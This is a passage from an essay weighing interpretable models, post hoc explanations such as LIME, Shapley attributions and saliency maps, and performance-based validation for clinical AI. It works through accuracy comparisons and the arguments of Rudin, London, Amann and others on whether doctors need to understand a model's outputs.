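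prediction error + λ × number of findings that earn points

The number λ is the penalty for each finding added to the table. If developers measure error as the share of patients misclassified and set λ to 0.01, an extra finding must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard because 46 findings with 21 possible values each give more than 10⁶⁰ possible tables. RiskSLIM can rule out huge numbers of them at once, and Rudin reports that it finds the best table, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of findings is moderate. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is simpler but tends to give a less accurate score.

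Point-based scoring doesn't work for images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Designers have instead tried to make neural networks base their predictions on features that doctors recognise.

One approach is the concept-bottleneck model, which Innani and colleagues describe for tissue slides. The model first estimates features that pathologists know, such as dead tissue or invading immune cells, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates. If the last step is a short weighted sum, a pathologist can follow it and compare each estimate with the slide.

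Another approach uses stored examples. Rudin describes a network, built by Chen, Li and colleagues, that selects small patches of its training images as typical of each class. It looks for parts of a new image that resemble these patches and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class, so the comparisons are part of the classification itself rather than a post hoc explanation. In their demonstration on photographs of birds, the network identified a sparrow by comparing the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows it had seen in training.

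Both designs still rely on many opaque layers to estimate the concepts or similarities. A radiologist could see that a shadow closely resembles a stored tumour but could not tell whether the network was responding to its shape, its brightness or some quirk of the scanner. By the definition adopted here, only the final step is interpretable. *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin accepts that no single definition is possible, because what counts as readable depends on the field. That seems sensible for researchers, but it would make it hard for a regulator to decide whether an image network qualified.

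### Must readability cost accuracy?

Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never improve it. They reason that the readable models for a task are a subset of all the possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set.

They apply this argument to explainable AI in general, but it only works against a demand for interpretable models. Adding an explanation to an opaque model does not change its predictions, so it does not limit the choice of models.

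The argument against interpretable models is valid but weaker than it sounds. It leaves open that they could be just as accurate. It also concerns the best models that could exist, while developers have only the models that training produces from limited data. A more flexible model has more opportunities to fit accidents of the training data, so a restricted one may do better on new patients. Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers can guard against this by testing on data they have held back. They also say it is a fault of particular models, not of the whole class, but a hospital has to choose between particular models.

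Rudin replies that many different models are often almost equally accurate. She calls them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model whose error is within some small margin of the best. It can be large and varied when data are limited, and a larger set is more likely to include a model that people can read.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalized this idea by proving that, under certain assumptions, a simpler class contains a model about as accurate as the best in a larger one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the main assumption, that simple models lie close to the complicated ones throughout the set. This assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and a hospital would find it hard to check. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests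 the more practical test of trying several very different kinds of algorithm on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is worth searching for.

Rudin also argues that readability can increase accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Medical records could benefit in the same way, since they also contain errors, such as the heart rates recorded as zero. But the New York project is a single case outside medicine, and an opaque model could also have used the corrected data.

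### Comparisons on patient records

The theory doesn't settle how much accuracy a readable model loses in practice. For records made up of familiar measurements, the loss is often too small to matter. Besides the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues tested their model on hospital readmissions, training it on 195,901 patients. Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, predicted how 314 stroke patients would be doing after three months. The table gives the AUCs from these studies and from the heart attack survey.

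| Outcome | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best opaque model in the table of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Readmission within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Poor outcome after stroke (Zihni and colleagues) | 0.83 | not tested | 0.83 |
| Past heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |

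The pneumonia result is better described as a draw than as a win for the additive model. The comparison did not include a new neural network, and the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset. The stroke study is too small to settle much, since an opaque model has little chance of finding subtle patterns in data from 314 patients with seven inputs.

The survey by Bin Tareaf and colleagues is the strongest evidence in the table. They decided before the comparison that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the additive model scored within that margin of all nine models it was compared with. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. When they removed two inputs that people mostly acquire after a diagnosis of heart disease, every model lost about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between the remaining models.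 However, their models identified past heart attacks from survey answers, which is a different task from predicting what will happen to a patient in hospital.

The readmission result supports Rudin's view less well. The additive model performed as well as the best opaque one, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues handled this by showing only the terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. A doctor can check an individual prediction that way, but nobody is likely to read thousands of graphs to find another asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues did not test a model short enough to read in full.

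Other recent results suggest that making a model interpretable slightly reduces its accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable and compares it with XGBoost, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees. The interpretable network was slightly less accurate on four datasets and about equally accurate on two.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) describes a new kind of opaque model that learns general patterns from a large collection of tables before it is applied to a hospital's records. One family of these models, TabPFN, had an average score of 0.854 across 49 datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. If that lead carried over to medicine, readable models would have to perform better to match opaque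 ones.

So far it has carried over only in part. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the latest version of TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) and a heart dataset (0.901 against 0.885), though the margins of error overlapped. It did clearly worse than XGBoost on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792). In the heart attack survey, the best of the new models beat the additive model by only 0.001, and it took about 19 minutes to score a set of people that the additive model scored in a tenth of a second.

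### Comparisons on images

The evidence for images is much thinner. Rudin says that networks with stored examples have been "approximately as accurate" as the opaque networks they came from, but she gives no figures, and her example is the bird photographs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* also reports equal accuracy for these networks and for networks that keep different concepts apart internally. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, add that Rudin and a co-author, Radin, cite several image studies in which readable models were not significantly less accurate. These claims show that readable models can lose little accuracy on some images, but they are a weak basis for expecting the same of chest X-rays or tissue slides, where the important differences may be harder to name than a bird's markings.

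Blackman and Veerapen's argument also has more force here, because a concept-bottleneck model can use only the concepts its designers thought of. The network that estimated a 9% risk of death for a pneumonia patient seemed to rely on the heart and liver. If those areas do carry information about survival, a model restricted to a radiologist's list of lung findings would miss it. If the network had learned an accidental pattern in its training data, the restriction would have protected the patient. Without knowing which is true, nobody can say whether a readable model would have been better for that patient.

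### What Rudin would require

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. This is narrower than the ban on all black boxes that her article's title implies. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she had not come across such an application in her own work.

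Blackman and Veerapen's argument does not defeat either proposal, because both would still allow an opaque model that is more accurate. But the proposals would be hard to enforce. A company that charges for each prediction could lose that income if a table that anyone can copy worked as well, so it has little reason to search hard for one. Good readable models also take time and expertise to build, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. A regulator would have to ask who had built the readable competitor and how hard they had tried. It would also have to define "equally well", as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did when they fixed their margin in advance.

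Some would accept a readable model even if it were less accurate. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", since missed diagnoses lead to deaths. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be lethal too. Patients benefit from a prediction only if a clinician acts on it sensibly, and experts tend to reject advice from algorithms that seem opaque to them, even when following it would give better results. A slightly less accurate model that doctors used well could therefore save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignored. Comparing the models' AUCs cannot show whether it would do so in a given hospital, because that depends on how clinicians behave.

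## The view that an opaque model must explain its outputs

Some people who share Rudin's worries would still let a hospital use an opaque model if clinicians get reasons along with its outputs. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, set out the medical case for this view. They agree that an explanation added to an opaque model is less accurate than one read directly from an interpretable model. But they think neural networks may be better at some tasks, and that an approximate explanation of a better model is worth having.

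Amann and colleagues' main argument concerns the errors that remain even after thorough testing, which someone has to catch patient by patient. Random errors come from noise and recording mistakes, and no model is free of them. Systematic errors arise when a model is used on patients unlike those in its training data. Amann and colleagues think explanations can help catch these errors, though mostly the systematic ones, because random errors are much harder to spot.

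Amann and colleagues also compare AI with laboratory tests. Doctors understand the chemistry behind a blood test, but the laboratory doesn't explain why a particular sample gave a particular result. By analogy, a general ranking of a model's inputs may be enough for some uses, while riskier ones need an explanation for each patient. One objection is that doctors already make life-and-death decisions on blood results without individual explanations. Amann and colleagues reply that going without an explanation is unjustified when one is available. They would accept performance alone only where no explanation is possible. That exception is very narrow, because some post hoc method will run on almost any model.

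### A fifth principle of medical ethics

Medical ethicists often judge a practice by four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy, and justice. Amann and colleagues argue that unexplained models threaten all four. In *AI4People*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues proposed adding a fifth principle for AI, explicability.

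Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets of AI principles and found that the four usual principles of bioethics plus explicability covered all 47 principles in them. Explicability combines intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, and accountability, which concerns who is responsible for how it works. The agreement among the six documents shows what guideline writers want, but not that they are right. Floridi and Cowls argue that the other four principles depend on explicability, because people can't tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, or hold the right person to account for an injustice without understanding how it came about.

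Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, argues that it would be irresponsible to use a pneumonia model that has learned the asthma pattern, because it may contain similar faults that nobody has found. Critics reply that the original four principles already forbid this, because avoiding harm requires oversight, respecting autonomy requires honest information, and justice requires a chance to appeal. They say explicability isn't a principle in its own right if it matters only because it serves these ends. Adams answers that ethical principles have always stood midway between general moral theory and clinical decisions, so one principle can serve others and still be a principle.

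This dispute is mostly about how to classify explicability, because both sides want explanations. For a hospital, it matters more whether explicability requires an explanation of each output, and on Floridi and Cowls' definition it may not. The documentation for the network described earlier clearly identifies who is responsible and partly explains how the network works, but it doesn't explain individual alerts. Adams notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted explicability as a principle. However, *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same group considers explainability useful but not necessary, as long as makers provide other kinds of transparency.

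### How post hoc methods work

To make a saliency map for an X-ray, software calculates for each pixel how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. It uses the same calculus as the training program, but holds the weights fixed and varies the image. A related method, class activation mapping, works with larger patches. It weights the patterns that the network's last layers detected in each part of the image by how much they count towards the diagnosis.

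Rudin objects that a saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights the heart, the network may have responded to an enlarged heart, a normal one or a pacemaker, and the map would look the same in each case.

Saliency maps require access to the network's weights. Three other methods only require running the model many times, so a hospital could in principle apply them to software whose internals it cannot inspect.

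One of these is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which imitates a model in the neighbourhood of a single patient. The software invents a large number of slightly altered copies of the patient, runs them all through the network and fits a simple model to the answers. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for the complexity of g

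Here z is an altered copy of the patient's data, f(z) is the network's output for that copy, and g(z) is the simple model's output. The factor π(z) is larger for copies more like the original data, so errors on them count for more. For an image, the copies have some patches blanked out.

Suppose the ward network gives a patient a risk of 31% at 26 breaths a minute, 29% at 25 and 33% at 27. LIME would estimate that each extra breath adds about 2 percentage points. A nurse could use this to judge how much a miscount of one breath matters. But if breathing slows to 20, LIME's simple model predicts a risk of 19%, while the network might give 27% because its curve flattens out. LIME's result also depends on how close a copy must be to count as similar, which someone has to choose.

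### Sharing out the credit

Shapley attributions divide a model's whole prediction among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a fair way to share a team's winnings among its members. Each input receives the average amount it adds to the prediction, calculated over every order in which the inputs could be introduced. The software that applies this method to models is usually called SHAP.

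Suppose a model estimates the risk of a serious complication after surgery from two factors, diabetes and a treatable infection. The model gives a risk of 10% to patients with neither, 20% to those with only diabetes, 30% to those with only the infection, and 60% to those with both. For a patient with both, the explanation method has to divide the increase of 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%, between the two factors.

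If A joins first, it adds 10 points, and B then adds 40. If B joins first, it adds 20 points, and A then adds 30. The shares are the averages:

A: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

B: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points

An additive model that starts at 10% and always adds 20 points for A and 30 for B also gives shares of 20 and 30, because the order in which A and B are added makes no difference.

| | Model in which A and B interact | Purely additive model |
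|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with A only | 20% | 30% |
| Risk with B only | 30% | 40% |
| Risk with both | 60% | 60% |
| Shapley share of A | 20 points | 20 points |
| Shapley share of B | 30 points | 30 points |
| Predicted risk once B is gone | 20% | 30% |

A surgeon would see the same prediction and the same explanation from either model. But once the infection has cleared, the first model predicts a risk of 20% and the second predicts 30%. If the hospital operates only on patients whose risk is below 25%, the models lead to opposite decisions. The surgeon might naturally read "30 points for the infection" as the amount by which treating it would lower the prediction, but the first model's prediction falls by 40 points.

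Both predictions may also be wrong about the patient. People who have just recovered from an infection may differ from people who never had one, and the model may have learned only from the second group. Amann and colleagues (2022) warn that clinicians may mistake explanations, which reflect only correlations in the data, for claims about causes.

Real models add practical difficulties. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia dataset have about 70 trillion combinations, so the software would have to take shortcuts or estimate the shares from a sample. It also needs a way to represent an absent input, since most networks can't run with a blank. A common solution is to borrow values from other patients, which can produce impossible people, such as a pregnant 86-year-old. The usual starting point is the model's average prediction, so the shares explain why a patient's prediction differs from the average,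 not from a healthy person's.

A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the infection, the predicted risk would be 20%," would have answered the surgeon's question. To find one, the software runs the model on altered versions of the patient's data, looking for a small change that moves the output past a chosen threshold. Amann and colleagues note that counterfactuals are easy to understand because people often explain things to each other by this kind of contrast. However, useful ones can be difficult to find and take a lot of computation. "If you were 20 years younger" may be true of the model without helping the patient. Several changes may also work equally well, and the user may see only one.

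### Whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan lists worries about opacity that concern justification, discrimination, and disagreement between a clinician and a machine.

Amann and colleagues fear that doctors who cannot understand a model's reasoning will follow its recommendations anyway to protect themselves from blame. With an explanation, doctors could assess whether an output seems trustworthy and adapt it to the patient. It would also help them answer patients who ask why they are being offered a treatment.

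Hatherley and colleagues, in their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, accept that explaining an output does not show that it is true. If an attribution indicates that the ward network relied on a patient's breathing rate, relying on it may still have been a mistake. They argue that an explanation can still be part of a doctor's evidence, especially when it comes with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call "institutional explanations". These inform users about who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias and how they worked with clinicians. Hatherley and colleagues would add information on the system's reliability, its training data and the unusual cases in which it tends to fail.

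This makes it hard to tell how much of the justification comes from the post hoc explanation. If about 31 in 100 patients with a score of 31% deteriorate, a nurse already has a good reason to take the score seriously. The attribution can link that general record to the individual patient by showing that this score depends heavily on a breathing rate of 26, which is therefore the reading to check first.

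Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, think a model's accuracy is usually enough to justify treating the current patient. They think the strongest reason to want a scientific explanation is that it could improve the care of future patients. But they insist that users know exactly what a model's terms mean. They cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model uses can't know what to do about its warning, and a list of the inputs that influenced the warning won't help.

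### Whether anyone can detect discrimination

Krishnan's second problem is that an opaque model may treat some patients unfairly without anyone noticing. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues warn that people may mistake a model's hidden prejudices for general rules. Amann and colleagues argue that explanations can expose such faults early. They give the examples of an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to recognise high-risk patients on X-rays but had learned to recognise the machine used for intensive-care patients. A saliency map that kept highlighting snow, or the marks of one machine, would give developers a reason to investigate before testing the model on patients.

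Explanations of this kind are best at revealing that a model relies on the wrong part of its input, but discrimination often has other causes. Amann and colleagues also cite a system that discriminated against people of colour, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. It was meant to identify patients who needed extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of their care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. An attribution could have described the prediction of cost perfectly without showing that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer's team found the bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

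Faulty measurements cause a similar problem. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, point out that wrist-worn heart rate monitors are less accurate on dark skin. If a model receives a wrong heart rate, the attribution will show how much that number contributed to the output, but not that the number is wrong or that the error is more common in some patients. An attribution can also look fair when the model relies on a proxy, such as an address that is closely correlated with race.

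Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations sometimes miss a model's reliance on accidental patterns and can themselves be biased. They reply that human explanations are often biased too, and that developers can reduce the problem, for example by combining several explanations. This is a fair defence of using explanations alongside other checks, but it doesn't show that a hospital could rely on explanations to find discrimination, which is a pattern across many patients and may not be visible in any single case.

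### How to settle a disagreement

The case for explanations is stronger when a model's prediction contradicts a clinician's judgment about a patient. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors wanted fuller explanations in such cases. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that health professionals were most interested in explanations of individual outputs, and above all wanted to know which features had mattered. The need may be greatest where other evidence is scarce. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that doctors in poorer countries often can't resolve such a disagreement by ordering another test or asking a specialist.

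An attribution can settle a disagreement by directing the nurse to a faulty reading, as with the slipped oxygen sensor. If every reading is correct but the attribution assigns a large share of the output to an input the nurse considers irrelevant, it shows where the disagreement lies but not who is right. The network may have picked up a real warning sign that the nurse doesn't know about, or it may have learned an accident of the training data. Attributions are therefore more useful for resolving disagreements about the facts of a case than about medicine.

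Amann and colleagues (2022) examine a model that Copenhagen's emergency service uses to listen to calls and alert the dispatcher if someone's heart may have stopped. Fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of those that do. On past calls, the model alone recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

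The model did not show which words had set off an alert or how certain it was. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers therefore couldn't judge the alerts and relied on their own judgment instead. This is plausible, but the trial did not test a version with explanations, and the model also raised many false alarms. Under the official procedure, dispatchers could already resolve a disagreement quickly by asking the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If they did not do even that, highlighting the words behind an alert might not have changed much. Amann and colleagues are more cautious than they were in 2020. They conclude that whether explanations add anything depends on the system, its users and the setting, so each system needs its own assessment.

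### Krishnan's doubt

Krishnan argues that interpretability has no precise meaning for algorithms, and she did not raise the three problems to show that models must be interpretable. She argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and may overlook other solutions if they treat its absence as the problem itself.

She also separates causes from justifications. In a summary with the same title as her paper, *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be complete and accurate, but it would not be a reason to believe the answer. Similarly, a perfect account of a network's calculations might not give a doctor better grounds for accepting its output. In *All you need is….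 justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) make the related argument that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this matters more than whether they can inspect its inner workings.

The cases above give Krishnan a good deal of support. Test results can justify relying on a score, comparisons between groups can reveal discrimination, and asking the caller another question can settle a disagreement. But each method has gaps. People can compare only the groups they think of comparing, and researchers discovered the asthma pattern by reading a rule, not by testing for it. Krishnan shows that explanations aren't the only way to solve the three problems, but not that a hospital can do without them. She says she has no "decisive case" for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*,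 likewise find her claim about other solutions compelling but see no reason to stop trying to define the term.

Hatherley and colleagues can accept most of this, but they reject the idea that opacity is a single problem with a single solution. They defend post hoc explanations only as one useful tool among several.

### The charge of approximation

Their main opponents object instead that post hoc explanations are not true to the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that these methods do not reproduce the model's computation and that two of them may contradict each other about the same prediction. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, call such explanations "fool's gold" because they make users feel that they understand a model when they don't. The defenders claim that an approximate explanation can still be worth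 having. Later sections examine how often the methods are unfaithful and whether they help clinicians in practice.

They reply in part that people's explanations are no better. Those are also post hoc, as Lipton observed, and others rely on them anyway. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add that doctors used general anaesthetics for many years without knowing exactly how they cause unconsciousness. This second comparison is weaker, because a doctor's admission that nobody knows how a drug works is an incomplete explanation, while a saliency map that highlights the wrong organ is a false one.

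Adams also argues that a doctor's decisions, unlike a machine's, can be explained partly by the surrounding social structures, even if the doctor's own account is unreliable. But a model has developers and regulators around it too, so this difference is one of degree. It may matter more that a colleague can question a doctor further, ask about a slightly different patient and notice when the answers are inconsistent.

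The stronger reply is that simplifying an account can itself improve understanding. Erasmus and colleagues describe interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they allow the new one to be approximate. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that science makes good use of models and idealisations that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can make such predictions knows something about the model, even if they can't follow its calculations.

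Hatherley and colleagues concede more than they need to when they write that any match between a post hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. A counterfactual comes from running the model on altered patient data, so "without the infection, the predicted risk would be 20%" is true of the model. The Shapley shares of 20 and 30 points are also correct as averages, and mislead only if the surgeon uses them to predict what will happen after treatment. Whether an approximation is good enough therefore depends on what the user wants to predict with it.

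This also limits the comparison with human reasons. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really motivated by fear of losing influence. The lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager would reject it even if there were money, so anyone who believed the stated reason would wrongly expect approval once the money arrived. Similarly, an explanation that gives sound medical reasons the network did not use may support a doctor's decision about one patient, but it will mislead a doctor who uses it to predict the network's output for the next.

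## The view that proof of performance is enough

In 2019 Alex John London argued that doctors usually don't need an account of how a model reaches its outputs. He thinks hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, by testing whether it works, and that they have no general reason to prefer an interpretable model to one that performs better. Rudin and the defenders of post hoc explanation disagree with him, since both think doctors need some account of how the model works.

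### Why London trusts tests more than theories

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge needs a particular beam because they know enough about loads and materials to calculate how a design will behave before construction. A client can question those reasons and see which choices are negotiable. Many people expect the same of doctors, and therefore of software that advises doctors.

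But doctors know much less about the body than engineers know about bridges. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for about half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. McCoy and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, give the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery for obesity as further examples. Doctors accept these treatments because patients do well with them.

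London also gives cases in which a convincing theory did harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from coming back, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In a trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed the disease and died more often than the comparison group. McCoy and colleagues mention drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors prescribed to prevent deaths among heart attack patients but which increased them. According to London, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

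London thinks theories are useful because they suggest what to test, but he claims that a well-run trial is usually better evidence than the theory that inspired it. If researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group, they can find out that the treatment helps without knowing why.

If performance tests are the better guide, choosing a less accurate model because it is interpretable may harm patients. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. An opaque model with a sensitivity of 92% misses 8 of them, and an interpretable one with a sensitivity of 85% misses 15. If the interpretable model's specificity is also one percentage point lower, 99 more healthy people have unnecessary follow-up tests. London would accept these harms only with firm evidence of a larger benefit to patients.

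Rudin wants models that people can read and that also test well, so the history of mastectomy, which warns against trusting an explanation instead of a test, doesn't count against her proposal. London must also claim that reading a model adds too little to justify any loss of accuracy. His reason is that models learn associations, which may not be causal. For example, one model of hospital readmission for heart failure linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk. This doesn't tell a doctor how to keep the patient out of hospital, and a more plausible association might mislead the doctor. Still, an association can show a reader that a model is unsuitable for a decision, as the asthma rule did.

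### Reliability without inspection

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when a doctor is justified in believing an opaque model. They first object to added explanations. If a second program draws a heatmap to show how a network reached its diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be as hard to inspect as the network. They conclude that the explanation only moves the problem from the network to the second program.

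This objection doesn't affect interpretable models, which need no second program. Their accuracy on patient records has been close to that of black-box models, which is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's suggestion that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. Developers can also test whether the areas a heatmap highlights influence the model's output. An explanation method could then earn trust through its record, as Durán and Jongsma think a model does.

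Computational reliabilism holds that people are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Its proponents imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that hospital staff may trust a dose without following the calculation if they have good evidence that the program is reliable.

Durán and Formanek had earlier described four sources of such evidence for computer simulations. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can also check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some simplification in it, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts to judge the program and its results. Durán and Jongsma would add insight into the model's inner workings as a fifth source. They call it necessary, which contradicts their claim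 that reliabilism doesn't require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one of their critics' main worries is whether reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

A harder problem is that "most of the time" depends on which patients one counts. Suppose the program is 98% reliable, giving the right dose to 980 of 1,000 patients. If 50 of the patients have failing kidneys and 15 of the 20 errors fall among them, it is only 70% reliable for that group. A doctor treating someone with failing kidneys should use the second figure, but will know it only if someone has calculated it.

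Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable result doesn't tell a doctor what to do. Suppose a model correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would think it safer to give antibiotics at once. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Even if the doctors agree about the risk, they still have to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of unnecessary treatment, and an explanation of the model wouldn't do that for them either.

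### Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard

Defenders of opaque models often say that critics demand more of machines than of doctors. Durán and Jongsma cite the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues, who, like Lipton, doubt the reasons people give for their own decisions. London gives the example of a doctor who decides that a trial's result doesn't apply to a patient with several other illnesses. The doctor relies on associations learned from experience, which nobody else can inspect, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

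London also asks what critics mean by "interpretable". Doctors and neural networks both meet the standard if it only requires that someone can give plausible reasons for a decision afterwards, and both fail it if a person must be able to step through every calculation.

Blackman and Veerapen extend the argument to everyday practice. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They report that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and conclude that guidelines are effectively black boxes too. Doctors consult guidelines without feeling bound by them, and Blackman and Veerapen think doctors could treat an opaque model the same way. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners, which doctors use without understanding how they work, because the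 radiologists who read the scans do understand the physics.

Poor evidence and opacity are different faults, which weakens the comparison with guidelines. A guideline normally states which patients it applies to, and many grade the evidence for each recommendation, so a doctor can see that one is only opinion and give it less weight. London's dilemma also leaves out a middle case. Doctors can't trace the activity of their own neurons, but they can name the findings they relied on. A colleague can then check those findings against the patient's record, even if the doctor's account of how they led to the decision is unreliable.

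The charge of a double standard is strongest against someone who rejects an accurate network only because it is opaque, but accepts the judgement of a less accurate doctor whose reasoning is just as hidden. It doesn't show which standard is right, since a hospital could respond by asking its doctors to justify their judgements better.

### What a doctor who prescribes lithium knows

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, accepts that nobody can explain why lithium works but denies that prescribing it is like following an opaque model. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that the patient has unstable moods, can look up who took part in the trials and how often the drug helped, and can say which of these facts mattered to the decision. If the trials included hardly anyone of the patient's age, the doctor can decide against the drug. An opaque model may estimate how likely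 a treatment is to work, but the doctor cannot tell which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

Chan identifies a gap in the comparison with drugs. London's examples all concern not knowing how a drug works in the body, which is different from not knowing why someone chose it for a particular patient.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, as with the people in a drug trial. Chan objects that the doctor still wouldn't know whether the model gave any weight to age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen seem to be right when the question is whether test results apply to a patient. If a model has proved accurate for 2,000 people over 80, a doctor has good reason to rely on it for an 85-year-old, whatever weight it gives to age.

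Chan's objection matters more when the doctor wants to adjust the advice. Suppose a model recommends a dose of lithium for a patient whose failing kidneys clear the drug slowly. If the dose already accounts for this, lowering it further would leave the patient undertreated. If it doesn't, the recommended dose could be toxic. A doctor who had worked out the dose unaided would know whether it accounted for the patient's kidneys.

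Chan would allow opaque models in two situations. One is when the doctor can confirm the output independently, as a writer does with a suggestion from a spellchecker. The other is when the patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose, which is also a common justification for experimental treatments.

These exceptions leave out some of the most useful models. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, distinguishes models that are about as accurate as clinicians, such as a second reader of mammograms, from those that are far more accurate, such as models that predict kidney failure from a patient's records. Clinicians can't independently confirm a prediction based on more variables than they can weigh. Chan admits that finding what doctors would miss is a large part of the appeal of opaque models, and cites an American estimate that diagnostic errors contribute to about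 10% of patient deaths.

Chan nevertheless thinks that good care requires an ability to explain, partly because patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to their treatment. London could accept this benefit, since researchers could measure it in a trial and compare it with the loss of accuracy.

### From accurate predictions to better health

In their 2023 defence of interpretable medical AI, Hatherley and colleagues grant that the comparison with drugs is a powerful objection to banning opaque models. But they argue that London moves too quickly from accurate predictions to better health, because what people do with a prediction also depends on what insurers will pay for and how courts assign blame.

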